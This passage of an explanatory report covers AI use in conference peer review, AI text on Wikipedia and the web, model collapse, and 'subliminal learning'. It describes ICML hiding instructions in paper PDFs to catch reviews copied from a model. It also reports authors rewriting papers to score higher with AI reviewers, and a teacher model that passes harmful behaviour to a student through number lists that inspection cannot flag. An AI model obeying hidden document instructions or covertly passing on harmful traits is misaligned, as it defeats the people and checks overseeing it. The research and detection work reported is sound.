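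AI-generated scores also seem to predict the final decision less well than human scores. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined 8,015 ICLR papers that had at least one fully AI-generated review and one other review. Human scores would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, and AI scores 71%. If area chairs recognised AI reviews and gave them less weight, that would have widened the gap.

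### Why three similar reviews tell a conference less

Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they read independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 78%. If all three paste the paper into the same model and get the same answer, the chance falls to 40%.

Similar reviews can also make a mistaken objection look well supported, because an area chair who sees three reviewers agree has good reason to believe them.

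Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers and found that the agents' reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews were. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The agents also repeated themselves across papers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

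Gusev compared the problems that reviews identified, because similar wording doesn't prove that two reviews found the same problems. An AI model listed the criticisms in each review and grouped those that described the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review lists five problems, another lists eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

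Average overlap between reviews at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 meeting to 21.3% for 2027. Across both meetings, pairs of reviews that MELD had flagged overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. AI style explains little of that difference, since overlap rose by less than one percentage point when AI rewrote human reviews but kept the substance of their comments.

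The jump between the two years is harder to interpret. Unflagged reviews also became more alike, with overlap rising from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers had used AI in ways that left no trace. ICLR had also changed its form to ask for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have led more reviewers to name the same main problem. The new wording doesn't affect the comparison within papers, because all reviewers of a paper filled in the same form. However, nobody checked by hand how the model had grouped the criticisms.

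The measured loss is still modest. For the 2027 meeting, three reviews of the same paper together contained an average of 19.0 different problems, compared with 19.9 the year before. This count can't show whether reviewers missed the most important problem.

### Trials in which AI helped

Conferences have also tested uses of AI that keep the human reviews. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the trial, which covered more than 20,000 reviews and randomized which ones would get feedback. About an hour after submitting a selected review, the reviewer received private suggestions for making it more informative and could ignore them.

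About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative. The system commented on reviews that were already written, so reviewers had formed their own opinions before they saw any AI text.

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added an AI review to the human ones for its 2026 meeting, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Under the plan outlined in CSPaper's *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*, each paper kept at least two human reviewers, and the AI system gave no score and made no decisions.

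In a large survey, participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors. According to Baumann and colleagues, participants saw the two kinds as "complementary rather than interchangeable".

Human reviewers miss a lot, so AI reviews could help. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. A single disclosed AI review can add to what the human reviewers found. But if three reviewers each secretly replace their own reading with AI output, the conference loses three human opinions and may get only one distinct opinion in return.

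NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, set up an experiment for 2026 that could show how much guidance matters. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with a chatbot they can use as they like, or with one that structures the conversation.

### Policing single reviews

ICML's organisers checked individual reviews for forbidden AI use. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for any AI model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by chance.

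*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers rejected 497 papers that 398 of these people had submitted. They calculated that the chance of even one false accusation was one in 10,000.

The trap worked only if a reviewer gave the file to a model and copied the answer with little editing. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted using AI. Enforcement also created work for some area chairs, who had to find new reviewers after the organisers deleted the offending reviews.

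A detector would catch more people but also flag innocent ones. Even one false alarm per 1,000 reviews would mean about 50 wrongful accusations among the roughly 53,000 under the ban.

### Limiting the number of papers

Rules about individual reviews don't reduce the number of papers that need reviewing. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to ICLR rose from about 12,000 for its 2025 meeting to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

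Gusev's counts imply that, among ICLR papers with at least three reviews, the average number of reviews fell from 3.9 to 3.1 in a year. A third review raised five or six problems that the first two hadn't, and a fourth would probably raise nearly as many. Authors may therefore have lost more criticism from getting fewer reviews than from the reviews becoming more alike.

Some conferences now limit how many papers each author can submit. For 2027, ICLR allowed each person at most 20 papers, only one of which could lack an author qualified to review. Such papers had made up about 20% of submissions the year before. Organisers rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee.

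The limit of 20 could directly remove few papers, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the previous year. The other limit affects more people, but it gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified researcher as an author who did none of the work. Submissions tripled despite both rules, though they might have risen more without them.

ICML tried to stop authors from dividing one piece of work into many papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, its chairs explain that authors had to cite and discuss their own related submissions. If one paper broke the rules on abuse, the conference could reject every paper by any of its authors. This gives the head of a large research group a reason to check everything the group submits, which a reviewer of a single paper can't do.

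For 2027, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions. Submissions carry their authors' names and appear on a public list. The committee worried that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors couldn't answer questions about their results.

Each paper therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. That could save them from checking a long proof whose author can't explain it, but it also disadvantages good mathematicians who speak badly.

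The STOC list has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules. A limit per author doesn't cap the total, since a thousand new authors could submit one paper each without reaching the limit. The video requirement adds work for every paper, even one that AI wrote quickly.

Public submission also makes it easier to use AI in reviewing, because reviewers can give a public paper to a model without breaking confidentiality. STOC permits this if the authors consent, and holds reviewers responsible for what they write.

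### When AI-written papers meet AI-written reviews

One worry is that AI reviewers will favour AI-written papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzes more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences. The average scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025 seem at first to confirm this worry.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 |
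| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers an extra 0.25 points and AI-assisted papers an extra 0.63. But the gap between the two disappeared once Sharma and colleagues took the papers' quality into account. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

This result is more reassuring about fairness than about selecting good papers. Conferences need reviewers to separate weak papers from strong ones, and AI makes weak papers easy to produce. When the researchers had models write entire reviews, the scores were so close together that they barely distinguished good papers from bad. Reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than the models alone.

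The results come from a time when AI-assisted papers were rare. The researchers' method found substantial AI text in 26.7% of ICLR 2025 reviews but only 3.3% of papers. NeurIPS (2026) found that 28.2% of submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, had signs of AI text in every passage that Pangram's software examined.

Authors can also write for AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers using AI reviews of them, without human supervision. AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher, although the researchers attribute the gain to style rather than better science. The rewritten papers also became more similar to one another.

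Authors can also use AI to improve the science in their papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes a Google tool that authors could use to get comments on their drafts before the ICML 2026 deadline. Suppose a model can find eight of a paper's ten flaws, and the author fixes all eight before submitting. The paper is much better, but a reviewer who relies on the same model will probably miss the other two.

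## Wikipedia and the web as material for later models

Companies that build language models gather text from the public web, so papers, reviews, code and encyclopedia articles can all become training data. The next model then learns partly from what earlier models wrote. One bad article matters little among billions of English pages, but it can be a noticeable share of the training text available in a language with little writing online.

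### Small languages with few people to check

In September 2025 MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Jacob Judah into Wikipedia's smaller editions. Volunteers in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Many of the people who add such articles mean well but don't speak the language. They paste in machine translations of English articles without being able to tell whether the results make sense.

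Judah described a loop that affects many small languages. Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of online text in these languages, so developers train translation systems on it. A system that learns from bad translations produces worse ones, and some of those end up in Wikipedia too.

The damage depends on what share of errors each round passes on. Suppose a translation system would get 5% of sentences wrong even after training on clean text. If it also repeats a fifth of the errors in the text it learned from, its error rate settles at about 6% after many rounds. If it repeats four-fifths of them, the rate settles at 25%. When speakers of the language correct articles, the system has fewer errors to repeat. These numbers are illustrative, and Judah's evidence concerns the separate steps of the loop, not a measured decline over several rounds.

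Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, and its Wikipedia had almost nobody to fix errors. In September 2025, Wikipedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close it. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the committee's comment that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years and that most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from early experimental translation tools and some from newer ones such as Google Translate. The only active administrator had to find and delete it.

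The committee worried that the articles could misrepresent the language. It also cited the lack of a community and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland, so AI was not the only reason for the closure. Closing an edition doesn't remove its text from copies developers have already downloaded.

Automatically generated articles don't always ruin a Wikipedia edition. The first Wikipedia bot wrote articles from US census results, and *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. A program that puts population figures into a fixed sentence produces dull articles, but a speaker of the language can check the grammar of all of them by checking that sentence once. A translation system generates each sentence separately, so someone has to read them all.

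### New articles in the English edition

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people used AI to write. GPTZero flagged 5.4% of the new articles, or at least 4.4% after subtracting the 1% that were likely false alarms. The true share could be much higher, because nobody knows how many AI articles the detectors missed.

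Both detectors flagged the same 45 new articles. If they had flagged articles at random, they would have had about five in common. No older article was flagged by both, so most of the 45 probably contain AI text.

Brooks and colleagues read the 45 articles and their editing histories. Eight promoted organisations such as restaurants and small businesses, and eight pushed a view on a political subject. One editor changed the listed result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and within an hour created an AI-written article about an uprising there. Other articles, such as those on types of fungi, came from people who seemed to know their subject and used AI to write it up with good references.

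Flagged articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general, and less than a quarter as many links for their length. But a moderator or a bot had already put a warning on most of the 45, and the Albanian articles were gone by the time the study came out. The checks were working, though they took up volunteers' time.

The English edition has since tightened its rules. In November 2025 it adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026 editors accepted a broader guideline. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes months of heated debate before the decision, and ACS's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2.

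Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest small changes to their own writing and, under separate rules, to translate articles from other editions. An AI-like style alone does not justify sanctions against an editor, since some people write that way. The German edition had already adopted a comprehensive ban, backed by almost two-thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Since the autumn, Wikipedia's editing tool has warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a chatbot.

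The exception for translation can let errors into articles. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that editors had restricted several paid contributors because their AI translations added errors. Brooks and colleagues found that one editor of the Italian edition had created 57 flagged articles, apparently by translating French ones. Translation can carry an article that breaks one edition's rules into another edition, which may have fewer people to notice the problem.

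### How much of the web contains AI text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate for the wider web. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web and supplies much of the text in training data. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyze contained writing that AI had generated or edited. That share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

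Visokay and colleagues corrected the detectors' raw counts much as the word-count method does for scientific papers, with a detector's flag in place of a telltale word. If a detector catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 2% of human ones and flags 20% of all pages, the true share of AI pages is about 23%. The researchers estimated the false alarm rate from pages older than ChatGPT and the catch rate from collections of texts of known origin. They let both rates vary by language, and let the false alarm rate also vary with features such as page length and site type.

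| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most and best-connected links to them | 11.6% |
| Sites with the fewest | 27.5% |

The last group consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Together with the next least connected group, it accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021.

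Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* reports a much lower figure, with signs of AI writing on one in ten pages in July 2026. According to the methodology of Pew's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew sampled English pages from the same archive and used one of the same detectors, so its figure should be compared with 32.8%, not 24%. Pew did not correct for AI pages that the detector missed, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages and removed menus and other standard text before running the detectors. These differences would tend to make Visokay and colleagues' figure higher, but it is hard to say whether they explain a threefold gap.

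Pew also compared its detector with a commercial one from the same company, Pangram. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but detectors will often agree by chance when humans wrote nearly all the pages. After correcting for this, Pew puts the agreement at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Estimates for new pages are higher than those for the whole web. Among pages in Pew's July sample that carried a date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes a study with the same figure for websites newly published by mid-2025. The study also found signs that AI text was making the web's content less varied in meaning. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports on a count by the marketing agency Graphite, which covers only English articles and lists. Graphite found that about half of the new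 ones were written mainly by AI, and that this share had hardly changed since early 2025.

Even when the share of new pages containing AI text holds steady, the share of all pages containing it can rise, because people wrote most of the old pages. If 35% of recent pages contain AI text and recent pages make up 30% of the web, about 10% of all pages contain it. As people add new pages and take old ones down, that overall share moves towards 35%. Graphite's plateau is therefore compatible with the rising overall share in Visokay's data, though the plateau alone wouldn't explain why the rise has sped up. Visokay and colleagues also counted shop pages, business sites and much else that Graphite left out.

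### Training on nothing but the last model's output

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They trained each model on text generated by the one before it, whereas the models that Perez and colleagues tested only rewrote one another's texts.

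The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each short block of the articles and wrote a continuation, producing a new collection of the same size. The researchers trained the next model on that collection, had it write another, and so on.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted real Wikipedia text using *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When none of the original articles remained in the training data after the first round, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept a random tenth of the originals in each round, performance declined only slightly. In one example, a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours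 by the ninth generation.

Rare facts disappear first. If a model writes 10,000 sentences for its successor, a fact that normally appears in one sentence out of 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from all of them. A fact that appears in one out of 1,000 has less than a 0.01% chance. Once a fact is absent, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it from that collection. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare information early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data. Each model's limits and imperfect learning also contribute to collapse, because its successor inherits the resulting errors.

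### Adding new data to the old

Shumailov's experiments mostly discarded the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that existing web data isn't deleted each time a company releases a model. They compared two approaches, one that replaced the data in every round and one that added each round's output to all the earlier data.

They proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round has *T* data points with *d* input variables, and the noise has variance σ². The first model's expected error is

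σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

With a noise variance of 1, ten variables and 111 data points, this is 0.1. If each round's output replaces the old data, earlier work had shown that the error after *n* rounds is the first model's error multiplied by *n*. If the output joins the old data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the multiplier is instead

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. After ten rounds, the error in the example is 1.0 with replacement and 0.155 with addition. The error is smaller with addition because the *i*-th round supplies only 1/*i* of the data at the time, so its noise is scaled by 1/*i*, and its contribution to the squared error by 1/*i*².

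Adding data also makes the training set larger, which could help by itself. The researchers therefore considered a third case, in which the data grow just as fast but all of them come from the latest model. The multiplier is then roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows slowly but without limit. The last column below uses the same formula to show what would happen if every new round of data came from the real world.

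| Rounds | AI data replace the old | More AI data, old data discarded | AI data join the old | Real data join the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 | about 0.01 |

In this model, keeping the old data prevents a collapse, but the AI data add nothing useful. A developer who uses AI data to expand a dataset to ten times its original size ends up with an error 55% higher than at the start. Expanding it with real data instead would have cut the error by about 90%.

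Experiments with neural networks mostly gave the same result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, and stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated. Models of molecules behaved similarly.

Models that generate pictures of faces did less well, and their error rose slowly even with accumulation. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but features like glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Average error can hide this loss because few of the original pictures contain glasses.

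### What the real web resembles

The real web is a milder case than either experiment in three respects. Its archive keeps old text as new text is added. Common Crawl has kept its snapshots since 2008, so a developer can still train on text from before ChatGPT. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Finally, about three-quarters of the pages in Visokay's latest estimate show no AI text, whereas in Gerstgrasser's theory no new human data arrive.

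Web archives preserve older human text more reliably than the current web, where people rewrite and delete pages. But a model that has to know about this year's laws or software can't learn them from a 2019 snapshot. Developers also have limited computing power, and if they train on a sample of fixed size, each new batch of AI text leaves less room for older human text. A small language may have had very little human text to preserve.

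Theoretical work from 2025 makes a further objection. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a type of regression that even 1% of AI data in a training set can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The idea is easiest to see with an average. Suppose a developer estimates a quantity from measurements with a variance of 1, and a share *s* of them come from a model whose answers are too high by *b*. More measurements reduce the random error but never the systematic one, which contributes

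*s*²*b*²

to the squared error. If *s* is 1% and *b* is 0.5, an unlimited supply of mixed data is no better than 40,000 clean measurements. If *s* is 24%, it is no better than about 70. Real models are much more complicated than averages, and their mistakes differ, but the example shows how a model can avoid collapse and still be worse than it could have been.

Developers can reduce the share of AI text by filtering. If 24% of pages contain AI text, and a detector removes 80% of those pages along with 2% of the human ones, about 6% of the remaining pages contain AI text. These are the AI pages the detector couldn't recognise. A simpler filter is to prefer well-connected sites, where Visokay and colleagues found less than half as much AI text as on the least connected ones, but this would also remove most of the personal and local writing that makes the web varied.

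Filtering training data by quality may work better than filtering it by origin. *Beyond Model Collapse*, by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2025), found that training on AI-generated data could avoid the usual loss in performance if the good examples were selected first, even imperfectly. The tests included matrix calculations and news summaries. Code has a natural filter, because a developer can run a program before adding it to the training data. People who publish AI text also often choose the best of several drafts, so some selection happens before a crawler collects the text.

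Filters for AI text work worst in the languages where they are most needed. Visokay and colleagues decided not to use Binoculars on non-English pages after it recognised only 15% of the non-English AI text in the multilingual collection they used for testing. Judging the quality of a Greenlandic article requires knowing Greenlandic, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia had no one left who did.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

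Filtering by quality works only if harmful data look bad on inspection. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on those. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

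More serious traits also passed from teacher to student this way. In another test, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers after being trained on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time. Models trained on numbers from a normal teacher almost never did. AI models that examined the lists could not reliably detect the trait.

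The student generally picked up a trait only if it had started from the same base model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about a small first step of training. Let *T* be the change to the base model's internal settings that gave the teacher its trait, and *J* a table of how the model's outputs respond to each setting. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JT*. Training the student to imitate them changes its settings by some amount *S*, and

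*S* · *T* = η|*JT*|² ≥ 0

where η is the size of the training step. The product can't be negative, so the student's settings move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the data are about. A student with a different starting point has different settings, and the same change means nothing to it. The theorem gives the direction of the first step, not how strong the trait becomes.

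Later work has reproduced the result and found limits to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it with Google's Gemma 3 4B but found it fragile, since rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

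The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added settings and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect would matter less for training on the web, which normally adjusts all of a model's settings. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for its customers, so outsiders can't check the explanation on the models that showed the effect most reliably.

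Strong transfer between models is also unlikely on the web, since its AI text comes from many models and people edit some of it. The risk is greater inside a company that trains a new model on the output of an earlier one with the same base. A reviewer there could correctly approve 10,000 lists of numbers because nothing in any list is wrong, so the company would need to record which model produced its training data and test how the new model behaves after training.
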